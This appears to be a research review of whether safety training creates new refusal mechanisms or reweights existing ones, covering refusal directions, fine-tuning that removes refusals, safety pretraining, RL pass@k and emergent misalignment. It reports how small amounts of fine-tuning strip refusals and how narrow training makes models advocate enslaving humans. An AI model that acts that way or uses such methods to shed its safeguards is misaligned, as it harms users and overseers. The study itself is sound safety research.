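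In LLaMA 1 7B, adding the direction produced refusals but removing it did not prevent them, so the base model probably had other ways to refuse. With the base model's own direction, it often claimed that it didn't understand the request or couldn't do it. A commenter on the post also tried Pythia 12B, another model whose training data predates ChatGPT. It refused 13% of harmful requests, and all of them when the prompt described a helpful, polite assistant, though many of those refusals were also claims of incompetence.

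Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, reached a different conclusion. They calculated refusal directions for the Llama 3.1 8B base model and two models made from it: Meta's Instruct model and Tülu 3 SFT, which another group made with supervised fine-tuning alone. The base model's direction had low similarity to the other two. They then added the directions while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and counted refusals.

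| Model answering | Nothing added | Its own direction | The base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 59% | 59% |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction has limited effect afterwards. The Instruct result supports this, but the base model's direction still works fairly well in Tülu 3 SFT, at 85%.

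For comparison, the paper runs the same test with a direction that separates true statements from false ones. In the trained models, the base model's direction worked almost exactly as well as the models' own directions. Post-training therefore affected refusal much more than the representation of truth.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Putting the base model's direction into the aligned model tests whether the aligned model still responds to what the base model used. The reverse transfer tests whether the base model could already respond to the aligned model's direction, which matters more for whether training built a new path. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports refusals from this second test, and Du and colleagues accept that transfer from the aligned model to the base model works. Post-training could have moved refusal onto a different direction that the base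 model could already act on.

Another result in their study fits this explanation. The direction from Tülu 3 SFT made Instruct refuse 98% of harmless requests, although different groups had trained the two models separately. If each training run had built its own path from scratch, there would be little reason to expect the same direction to work in both models. A shared starting point in the base model would explain this result, but similar training data could too.

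The evidence for reuse is fairly good in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, though their pretraining data may already have contained chatbot refusals. The evidence is mixed in Llama 3.1, where removing the base model's own refusal direction lowered its refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%. The direction could therefore cause refusal in that model without being the main reason for it.

### More than one direction

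The usual method for finding a refusal direction subtracts the model's average representation of harmless requests from its average representation of harmful ones. This always returns one direction, even when refusal depends on several. Suppose a model represents weapons requests as (1, 0) and fraud requests as (0, 1), and refuses both. If the harmless requests average (0, 0), the difference between the averages points along (1, 1). Removing that direction from a weapons request leaves (0.5, −0.5), which keeps half of the original value in the first coordinate.

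Du and colleagues found that removing Tülu 3 SFT's own refusal direction lowered its refusals of harmful requests only from 99% to 79%, whereas the same test on Instruct lowered them from 98% to 1%. Tülu 3 SFT apparently relied on more than the one direction they found to refuse requests.

Nguyen and colleagues cite later work that describes refusal as a cone containing several independent directions, each of which affects refusal. On that view, the single direction is roughly the cone's axis. It remains useful for controlling a model, but two models could have similar axes even if the rest of their cones differ.

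Some of the directions may correspond to different reasons for refusing. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) separates a direction common to all refusals from parts specific to safety and to lack of knowledge. Adding random directions did not raise refusal rates as adding these did, so the increase doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. The paper's starting hypothesis is that safety refusals lie closer to the common direction.

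A common direction might explain why LLaMA 1 and Pythia produce claims of incompetence. People on the internet often write that they can't help because they don't know how, and a base model has to learn to predict such statements. Safety training could then link an existing "can't help" response to harmful requests, which would be reassociation, as in the monkeys. Nobody has yet tested this by following the same directions from pretraining through safety training.

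### How the training objective affects refusal

If safety training only strengthened one existing path, different training methods should produce similar mechanisms. Nguyen and colleagues tested three methods on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on examples that begin with reasoning about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

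The methods differed greatly in their effect on behaviour. The Llama base model gave unsafe answers to 65.5% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 34.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 6.7% after training with reasoning and 1.2% after ORPO. All three methods also made Llama refuse more harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, raising the refusal rate on these from 6.0% to between 34.4% and 59.6%.

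In all three models, every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO produced directions more like each other than like the one from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the signal along the refusal direction peaked in the middle or later layers after supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, but built up gradually after training with reasoning.

The researchers copied activations between runs on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find which parts of each model affected refusal. In Llama, one attention head had the largest effect after supervised fine-tuning, and it suppressed refusal. After training with reasoning, an MLP block near the end had the largest effect, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLP blocks. In Gemma, the effect was spread fairly evenly after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, but not after training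 with reasoning. In Qwen, MLP blocks had the largest effects after all three methods.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training with reasoning "installs a qualitatively distinct pathway", but a difference in timing could explain some of this result. A model that reasons before deciding whether to refuse has less need to represent a refusal by the end of the prompt, where researchers usually look for the refusal direction. Its later decision might still use the same path as the other models.

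The comparison has other weaknesses. ORPO needed pairs of answers, so it used 11,179 prompts while the other methods used 20,000, and its results partly reflect the different data. The ranking of the most important parts was also unstable in some models. Resampling the prompts for Gemma produced rankings that correlated at only 0.45 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.39 for ORPO.

Even so, the choice of method probably affects which parts of the network produce refusal. This is compatible with gating, because a base model may contain several paths to refusal and each method may strengthen a different one. The study's causal tests covered only the trained models. Running the same tests on the base models, with prompts that make those models refuse, would show whether the same heads and MLP blocks already contributed to refusal before safety training.

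## What the ease of undoing safety training does and does not show

A little further training can make an aligned model stop refusing harmful requests, even when the new data are harmless. The ease of this reversal is better evidence about what safety training left in place than about what it added, because a network can lose a new mechanism as quickly as an old one. Many researchers take it as evidence that safety training changed very little inside the model, but it supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems to.

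### How easily refusals disappear

Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning aligned models on commonly used, harmless datasets made them less safe, though harmful data reduced safety more.

Later work found the same problem with newer models and training methods. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) used DPO to train a Llama 3.1 base model until it complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. After a small amount of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, it complied with 67% of them. Using fifty times as much of the same data raised that figure by less than one percentage point.

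How much safety a model loses depends on the fine-tuning data. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models on seven datasets. Every dataset made the models' answers to harmful requests less safe, but ordinary data such as school maths did less damage than bad medical or financial advice. Safety gains sometimes survive further training, as they did when the agents mentioned earlier were trained for helpfulness.

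### Drift towards the pretraining data

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining because the pretraining dataset is much larger than the safety dataset. The paper calls this tendency elasticity.

Their theory treats training as data compression, because a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the safety data and $D_3$ a small new dataset. Ji and colleagues calculate how the model's compression of the first two changes as the third grows:

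$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|},\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is a normalised compression rate for dataset $D_i$, and $\Theta$ means "proportional to, within constant factors". If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the new data disturb the model's fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where a pull on the pair stretches the weaker spring more.

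Simple counting gives the same ratio. If the pretraining data contain 10,000 replies to harmful requests, 10% of them refusals, and the safety data add 100 refusals, a model that learned the pooled frequencies would refuse 10.9% of the time. Adding ten replies that comply would then raise the model's average loss on the safety data by about 0.00099 and lower its loss on the pretraining replies by about 0.00001, a hundredth as much. The pretraining loss changes less because the model already fits the pretraining data almost as well as it can, and near the best fit a small change in the refusal rate barely affects the loss.

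The example also shows a weakness in the theory. A model that refuses 10.9% of the time has hardly changed, whereas real safety training often raises refusals above 90%. Ji and colleagues' theorem applies to a model trained on all the data as one pool, so the order of training doesn't matter. In practice, the most recent data have far more influence than their share of the total, which is why safety training works.

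The experiments tested two predictions. The first, called resistance, is that a model returns to its earlier behaviour more easily than it moves on to later behaviour. Ji and colleagues saved checkpoints while fine-tuning three Llama models, then trained later checkpoints to imitate the answers of earlier ones and vice versa. Imitating the earlier checkpoint gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. But the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case), and the loss also depends on how predictable the imitated answers are.

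The second prediction, rebound, is that models with more safety training lose their safety faster. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on varying amounts of safe answers and then on unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but their safety fell faster before the decline slowed, and it ended lower. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining.

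Other results conflict with this. *LoX* (2025) compared models aligned with different amounts of safety data. After later fine-tuning, the model aligned with the most safety data complied with 15% of harmful requests, compared with 33% for the model aligned with the least. The type of later training may explain the difference. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned on unsafe answers that directly opposed the safety training, while the *LoX* comparisons included fine-tuning on school maths.

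*Alignment Pretraining* tested elasticity over a much longer run of harmless training. One of its base models was trained on extra text about misbehaving AI systems and chose the misaligned action in 51% of test scenarios. Post-training lowered this to about 27%. If the model were elastic, further training should have moved the rate back up. The researchers fine-tuned this and other models on another 728 million tokens of code and multiple-choice questions, and the rates stayed roughly the same. The scenarios tested choices about behaviors such as deception and power-seeking, not refusals, so refusals might still be more fragile.

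*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual examples, proposing that a model reverts most when it trains on examples whose target answers differ sharply from its own predictions. This could help explain why a small dataset sometimes does far more damage than a huge one.

Even a correct theory of elasticity would not settle whether safety training reshapes the computation. Compression rates depend only on output probabilities, and the experiments by Ji and colleagues also measured outputs. Neither establishes their claim that alignment methods "do not truly penetrate the model representations", because a model's outputs could drift back if an old path to refusal weakened or if a new one stopped working.

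### How ordinary training could bend towards safety

Springer and colleagues offer an explanation based on the shape of the loss. They measure safety by the log-probability that a model gives to good answers on safety prompts. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$, safety falls by approximately

$$\Delta u\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly the model's answers respond to small weight changes in each direction. Springer and colleagues assume that only a few directions have a large effect.

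Fine-tuning that moved the weights in a random direction should be almost harmless, because in a model with 3 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, only about one part in 3 million of the change's squared length would lie in the sensitive directions. Real fine-tuning isn't random, but one might still expect the gradient for an unrelated task to lie outside those directions.

Springer and colleagues argue that training can enter the sensitive directions even if its first step avoids them. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights $\theta_0$. After a short training time $t$, with very small steps, the weights have moved by

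$$\theta(t)-\theta_0=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g+\cdots$$

The first term is movement in a straight line and the second is the bend in the path. If $P$ projects onto the sensitive directions, $Pg$ can be close to zero while $P(\nabla g)g$ is not. The size of $P(\nabla g)g$ is the key quantity, which Springer and colleagues call the curvature coupling, $\gamma$. The weights then move about $\gamma t^2/2$ into the sensitive directions. Damage grows with the square of that movement, so early in training the loss of safety is at least about

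$$\frac{\lambda\gamma^2t^4}{8}$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $F$ among the sensitive directions.

Suppose a model has a weight $w$ that helps with maths and a weight $s$ on which refusals depend. We measure both from their starting values, and the maths loss is $-w-ws$. At first $w$ is zero, so changing $s$ does not affect the loss, and the first training step changes only $w$. As $w$ grows, increasing $s$ also starts to reduce the loss. After training for time $t$, $w$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $t^2/2$. If the damage to safety is $4s^2$, it is about 0.0001 at $t=0.1$ and 0.06 at $t=0.5$, so training five times as long does over 600 times the damage.

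Springer and colleagues present this fourth-power law as an explanation for sudden safety failures, but damage that grows with $t^4$ starts very slowly. If the gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions from the first step, damage grows with $t^2$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. A collapse within the first few steps therefore fits direct overlap at least as well as it fits curvature. Direct overlap is also plausible because Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main weight changes from safety training were not specific to safety.

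Misalignment that emerged more slowly would fit the theory better. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models mastered a narrow fine-tuning task before they became misaligned, and stopping early preserved their alignment. However, this could also happen if becoming misaligned requires a larger change to the model than learning the task does.

The experiments support only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated $F$ from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. They then calculated how far each dataset's total weight change overlapped with those directions. When they trained all the weights, the overlap separated most of the damaging datasets from the harmless ones. It failed for one dataset, and it didn't clearly separate them with LoRA. The overlap is calculated from the weights at the end of training, so it can't show whether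 curvature moved them there. The researchers didn't measure the coupling itself because that would have taken too much computation.

The theory is also consistent with both accounts of safety training. A weight direction could be sensitive because it strengthens an existing path to refusal or because it supports a new one.

### From "easily undone" to "only reweighted"

Some argue that safety training must have reweighted existing paths, because later training quickly removes refusals. They reason that a behaviour that disappears quickly must depend on a small internal change, and that a small change can't be a new mechanism.

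Refusals often disappear quickly, but this doesn't mean the change behind them was small. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one task destroys performance on an earlier one. This can happen even when a network learned the earlier task from random starting weights, so that training had to build all the structure it used for that task.

The earlier example of a layer with three numbers shows how a new mechanism can be easier to undo than a strengthened old one. Training could produce the same rise in refusals by making a later block respond to a new third number or by raising an existing multiplier. Resetting one multiplier reverses either change. If gradient descent adjusts only that multiplier, each step changes the refusal score in proportion to the square of the activation being multiplied. That square is 0.64 for the new number and 0.09 for the old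 one, so the new mechanism disappears about seven times as fast.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that replaces a model's usual activations on harmful text with ones at right angles to them. This changes how the model processes harmful text, whereas ordinary refusal training only has to change the answer. Yet fine-tuning on harmless text soon made circuit breaking ineffective. The model may already have been able to produce the replacement activations, but a large change in how it processed harmful text was still easy to undo.

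The last step of the argument, which infers from a small change that training only reweighted existing paths, also fails because an entirely new connection can take very little information to specify.

How quickly harmful answers return is better evidence. A model learns chemistry or computer security over a huge amount of pretraining. If a short round of fine-tuning brings back detailed harmful answers that use this knowledge, the model can't have relearned it all from the new data. Jain, Kirk and colleagues found a similar effect, which they called "revival", in small transformers, where further training quickly restored abilities that fine-tuning had hidden under a wrapper.

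The same reasoning could help determine what happened to refusal. Researchers could remove a model's refusals, train it to refuse again and compare how long this takes with how long the base model took. If the model relearned faster than the base model had learned, an effect psychologists call "savings", part of what safety training added must have survived. Researchers would then need a separate test to find out whether that part was a new mechanism or a stronger version of an old one.

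### What stays behind when behaviour returns

Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024), in *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, looked for such leftovers in monkeys that controlled a cursor through a brain–computer interface. Each monkey used a familiar map from neural activity to cursor movement, learned a new within-manifold map and then returned to the familiar one. Its control of the cursor recovered, though on average it was slightly worse than before. The researchers tested whether its neural activity had also returned to its earlier state.

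Because the researchers knew both maps, they could take the activity recorded under the familiar map and calculate how it would have moved the cursor under the new one. They defined the memory trace for each target as

$$\text{memory trace}=v_{\text{after}}-v_{\text{before}}$$

where $v$ is the average speed towards the target, according to the new map, of activity recorded while the familiar map was in use. A positive value means that activity during the familiar task had become better suited to the new map, even though that map no longer affected the cursor.

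Across 43 sessions and 344 targets, the average trace was positive, and 218 of the targets had a positive trace. Traces were larger where the monkeys had learned more. Monkey L, which generally learned less than the other two, had no significant trace. Traces were at least as large for targets where the monkeys did as well as before or better, so incomplete recovery doesn't explain the result.

A trace can coexist with good performance because ten neural factors control only two cursor velocities. Most of the lasting change was in combinations of factors that had no effect on the cursor under the familiar map. When the monkeys returned to that map, their neural activity settled into a new pattern that also worked, rather than reversing the earlier changes.

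An aligned model that loses its refusals could likewise differ internally from its base model. Its activations have thousands of dimensions, so they could differ in many ways that don't affect the answers to a standard set of requests.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives an example from language models, though in the opposite direction. Researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then on helpful and harmless answers. The second round nearly eliminated misaligned answers to the standard questions, but some came back when a prompt resembled the original coding data. Fine-tuning that undoes safety training could likewise leave refusals behind in particular contexts, and a standard test would miss them.

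Simulations, however, partly support reweighting. Recurrent networks that learn the monkeys' sequence of maps by gradient descent develop memory traces without any special mechanism. When within-manifold and outside-manifold maps start out equally difficult, the networks learn the outside-manifold maps less well but keep larger traces of them. They forget the within-manifold maps faster when they return to the familiar map, probably because those maps are too similar to the familiar one for the networks to retain both.

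If language models behave the same way, the rapid loss of refusals is mild evidence that safety training reused existing patterns. But the difference in retention depends on how the tasks are presented. When a strong extra input marks which map is in use, networks retain both kinds of map equally well, and the traces shrink even when the networks keep their advantage in relearning. Chat models receive a similar signal from the markers around each conversation turn, so a small trace in one would not prove that it had forgotten anything.

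### Changing when the intervention happens

The most informative comparison is between safety training added after pretraining and changes to pretraining itself. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Other groups kept dangerous topics in the data and changed how the text presented them. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrote harmful documents to explain the dangers and added examples of refusals. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) trained models during pretraining to write short reflections on safety. *Alignment Pretraining* added synthetic text about AI systems that behave well, which made up about 1% of the data.

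| Intervention | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training after pretraining (*When Safety Routing Breaks*) | A small amount of harmless data | Compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 67% |
| Circuit breaking after pretraining (O'Brien and colleagues) | Harmless text | Protection soon disappeared |
| Dangerous biology removed from pretraining (O'Brien and colleagues) | Up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens on the missing topics | The models substantially resisted learning the topics |
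| Rewritten text and refusals in pretraining (*Safety Pretraining*) | School maths | Harmful compliance rose slightly, but nearly quadrupled in ordinary models |
| Safety reflections in pretraining (*Beyond Safe Data*) | Harmless data or harmful data | Harmful compliance stayed near zero or low |
| Text about well-behaved AI in pretraining (*Alignment Pretraining*) | 728 million tokens of harmless data | No return to the base models' behaviour |

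Data filtering withstood by far the most fine-tuning, up to 10,000 steps. According to O'Brien and colleagues, existing post-training safeguards typically fail within dozens or hundreds of steps of harmful fine-tuning. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and the filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt.

The comparison supports the view that ordinary safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights. A filtered model has to learn the missing facts, while a model trained to refuse only has to start using facts it already has. But filtering doesn't create a refusal mechanism, so we can't tell from the durability of filtering whether an aligned model's refusal mechanism existed before safety training or was created by it.

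O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowledge and propensities, which are tendencies such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents can keep a model from learning them. Propensities do not require such precise knowledge. The researchers also tested models from *Safety Pretraining* whose data excluded harmful text in general, and found that filtering did not consistently make the models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

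Pretraining on safety data is more comparable to safety fine-tuning, because both teach a model how to respond to harm. Its protection also has limits. In the tests for *Beyond Safe Data*, harmful fine-tuning pushed both SafeLM, an earlier safety-pretrained model, and an ordinary model above 75% unsafe compliance. The models with safety reflections remained much safer. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the extra pretraining text gave no meaningful protection against fine-tuning on narrowly harmful advice.

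Timing alone probably doesn't explain the more durable results. Models that receive safety data throughout pretraining usually see much more of it, and *LoX* found that more safety data also helped when developers added it afterwards. *Alignment Pretraining* partly separated timing from quantity. After post-training, models that had seen the synthetic text throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time. The rate was 15.2% for models that had seen about a tenth as much of the text, all in the final billion tokens of base training. A late intervention can therefore work nearly as well as an early one.

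Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the starting point more systematically. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and introduced the *Safety Pretraining* methods at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. Until then, the models saw only safe text. The base models in a fourth group, trained only on safe text, were the least safe. This suggests that a model needs some exposure to harmful topics before it can learn to avoid them, which fits the idea that refusal builds on an existing representation of harm.

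After fine-tuning on school maths, the models that started the interventions at about 20% were the safest under ordinary text generation. Sam and colleagues also tested how well a linear classifier could separate safe from harmful text using the base models' final activations. It worked best on the models that started the interventions at the beginning, especially if their data included tags that marked harmful passages. This result shows that the information was available, but not that the models used it to refuse. The models with the clearest separation were not the ones whose safety lasted best, so durability is a poor measure of how much training changed a model's representations.

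## Two test cases: training for reasoning, and narrow training that spreads

The two accounts imply different results for reinforcement learning for reasoning and for fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. If reasoning training only reweights existing paths, a base model given enough attempts should solve every problem its trained version solves. If narrow training reuses existing structure, its effects should spread along directions that researchers can find in the model before training. Neither case is safety fine-tuning, so how far the results apply to it depends on how the training differs.

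### The pass@k test

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a program checks the model's final answer to a maths or coding problem, and training makes responses with correct answers more likely. The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single response is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

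$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, the model solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. The average scores are:

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 49% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model solves four times as many problems as the base model with one attempt, but the base model solves twice as many as the trained model with 256 attempts. Researchers therefore use pass@1 to measure reliability and pass@k at large $k$ to measure which problems a model can solve at all.

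The pass@k test can't distinguish problems a model can't solve from problems it rarely solves. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is about 0.3%, so training that raised the success rate to 50% would look like a new ability. Pass@k also measures only outputs, so it can't show which internal path produced them.

### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to models trained on maths, code and image-based problems. The trained models did better at small $k$, but the base models caught up and usually did better once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead at $k=128$. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to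 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success, since a maths answer can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school maths problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is much harder.

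Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation (training on a stronger model's written solutions) produced a model that beat its base model at every $k$ tested. The limit that Yue and colleagues found therefore applies to reinforcement learning as people were practising it, not to post-training in general.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Liu and colleagues (2025) replied with ProRL, a much longer training run, and reported that it expanded the set of problems a model could solve. Later replies looked at which problems the training used and how it rewarded partial success.

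Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 1, so more training on that problem can hardly raise it. That training can, however, make the model's answers less varied and make it fail on other problems it could have solved. In one run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

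They also followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

These gains are weaker evidence of new abilities than they seem. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. When all eight training attempts are wrong, the update can only reweight the model's outputs, by making those answers less likely and shifting probability to other responses the model could already give.

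In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled what the base model saw in pretraining. They pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. On problems within the pretraining range, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond that range, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

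The models still needed some relevant pretraining. When the researchers set the same kind of arithmetic in an unfamiliar context, reinforcement learning failed if that context had made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less. When the context had made up 1%, reinforcement learning succeeded even on the longest problems.

The starting point also matters in ordinary language models. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint. When reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning on solutions to the same questions, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, which the supervised stage had already raised substantially.

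The reward also limits what a model can learn. If the reward depends only on the final answer and every attempt fails, the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing, as *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) explains. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows theoretically that, in the worst case, any method using such rewards may need exponentially many of them to improve much on the base model.

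Partial credit can get around this. In an experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model produced the target text about 0.5% of the time. Training that rewarded only complete success failed, but more frequent, finer-grained rewards raised the rate to nearly 50%. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used tasks that the starting model never solved in the attempts it was given. Training first rewarded the model for each test its answer passed, then only for answers that passed every test. After a long period with little progress, the model suddenly found the key strategy, and pass@k rose by nearly 100 percentage points. This is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make a model's existing solutions more frequent.

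### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

Such gains seem rare in released models. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models, including ProRL v2, with the reasoning models they were trained from. Yang split each gain in pass@1 into the parts due to finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part, after subtracting problems lost in the same way, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and maths problem sets.

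Eight failed attempts is a lenient test for calling a problem out of reach, so this small figure is strong evidence against new abilities. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5% still counted as such after more attempts or a closer reading. The number of training steps was almost unrelated to how many new problems a model reliably solved. All of ProRL v2's gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing before it ran out of tokens. However, the strict definition leaves out problems that the starting model never answered correctly but on which it sometimes ran out of tokens. If those count as unsolved, ProRL v2's figure rises to 6.7 points.

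Token-by-token comparisons also favour reweighting. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model answer competition problems and substituted the trained model's preferred next token wherever the two models' preferences differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing only the first word, "Alright", raised it to 13.2%. The opening matters here, as it does in shallow alignment, but most of the gain came from later tokens.

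Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied a small Qwen model using one set of features fitted jointly to the base model and all its training checkpoints. Early training mostly strengthened features for formatting, such as breaks between steps. When answers had to be in the right format, adding those features to the base model's activations raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%. The trained model scored 17.5%. After another 2,000 training steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training modestly improved reasoning.

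Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it can do every step but never combines them, training has to teach the combination. If the model can't do some of the steps, it has to learn those first. In Qu's experiments, small models that had mastered every step could still fail to improve with reinforcement learning when they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples made success possible, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains.

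Most of the conflicting results fit the view that reinforcement learning on ordinary maths problems mainly reweights what a model already does, but can build new combinations when the model already has the parts and the reward makes those combinations reachable. These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion weights, so they don't establish a limit on what the much larger training runs at leading developers can do.

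### What carries over to safety training

Fine-tuning can usually amplify refusal, because base models already refuse some harmful requests. The three base models described earlier refused 48% of the time on average. A model that refused each harmful request at that rate would have a 99.5% chance of refusing it at least once in eight attempts.

Pass@k is too lenient a test for this purpose, though. A model that refused at random 10% of the time would also refuse nearly every harmful request at least once in 64 attempts. Safety training has to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, while answering harmless ones. A base model might be able to decode a disguised request, recognise the danger and write a refusal, but never do all three together. Safety training would then have to teach a new combination of these skills, as in Qu's experiments.

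The analogy that Shida and colleagues draw between safety training and reasoning applies best to the reinforcement learning stage. Much safety training is supervised, so developers supply the refusals and the model doesn't have to find them by chance. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, supervised training on a stronger model's solutions expanded the range of problems the model could solve.

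Safety fine-tuning is usually brief, which favours reweighting. In the study by Du, Tang and colleagues, the early changes were mostly to formatting. The near-perfect similarity scores that Runwal and colleagues measured after reinforcement learning are also consistent with reweighting. Longer safety training could reshape the computation, just as monkeys learned outside-manifold maps over several days.

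Pass@k also measures a risk, because attackers can try again. A model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 92% chance of giving at least one in 256 attempts. The loss of variety that hurts reasoning models could help here if training removed the rare harmful answers.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it when they trained a model to write insecure code. The model began to advocate enslaving humans and to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming.

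In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. On eight open-ended questions, the resulting models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Copies trained on good advice from the same fields did so at most 0.4% of the time, so the subject matter didn't cause the misalignment.

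Wang and colleagues (2026) had found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that controlled the effect. A persona feature is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a type of character. Vetter and colleagues looked for such features by comparing the models trained on bad advice with the copies trained on good advice. Training on bad advice strengthened features for uncensored characters, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal and for being an assistant.

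They then tested causation by adding single features to the activations of aligned models. Adding one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, a higher rate than any of the harmful fine-tuning had produced. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. Subtracting one feature from the activations of the misaligned Gemma 2 models lowered their rate of misaligned answers to about 1%.

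These results show that the aligned models already had a path from persona features to misaligned answers. They don't rule out that training also added new structure, because the features came from existing autoencoders, which can miss new ones. The match was also imperfect, since only 20% of the candidate features produced misalignment and the features that training changed most weren't the ones that steered best.

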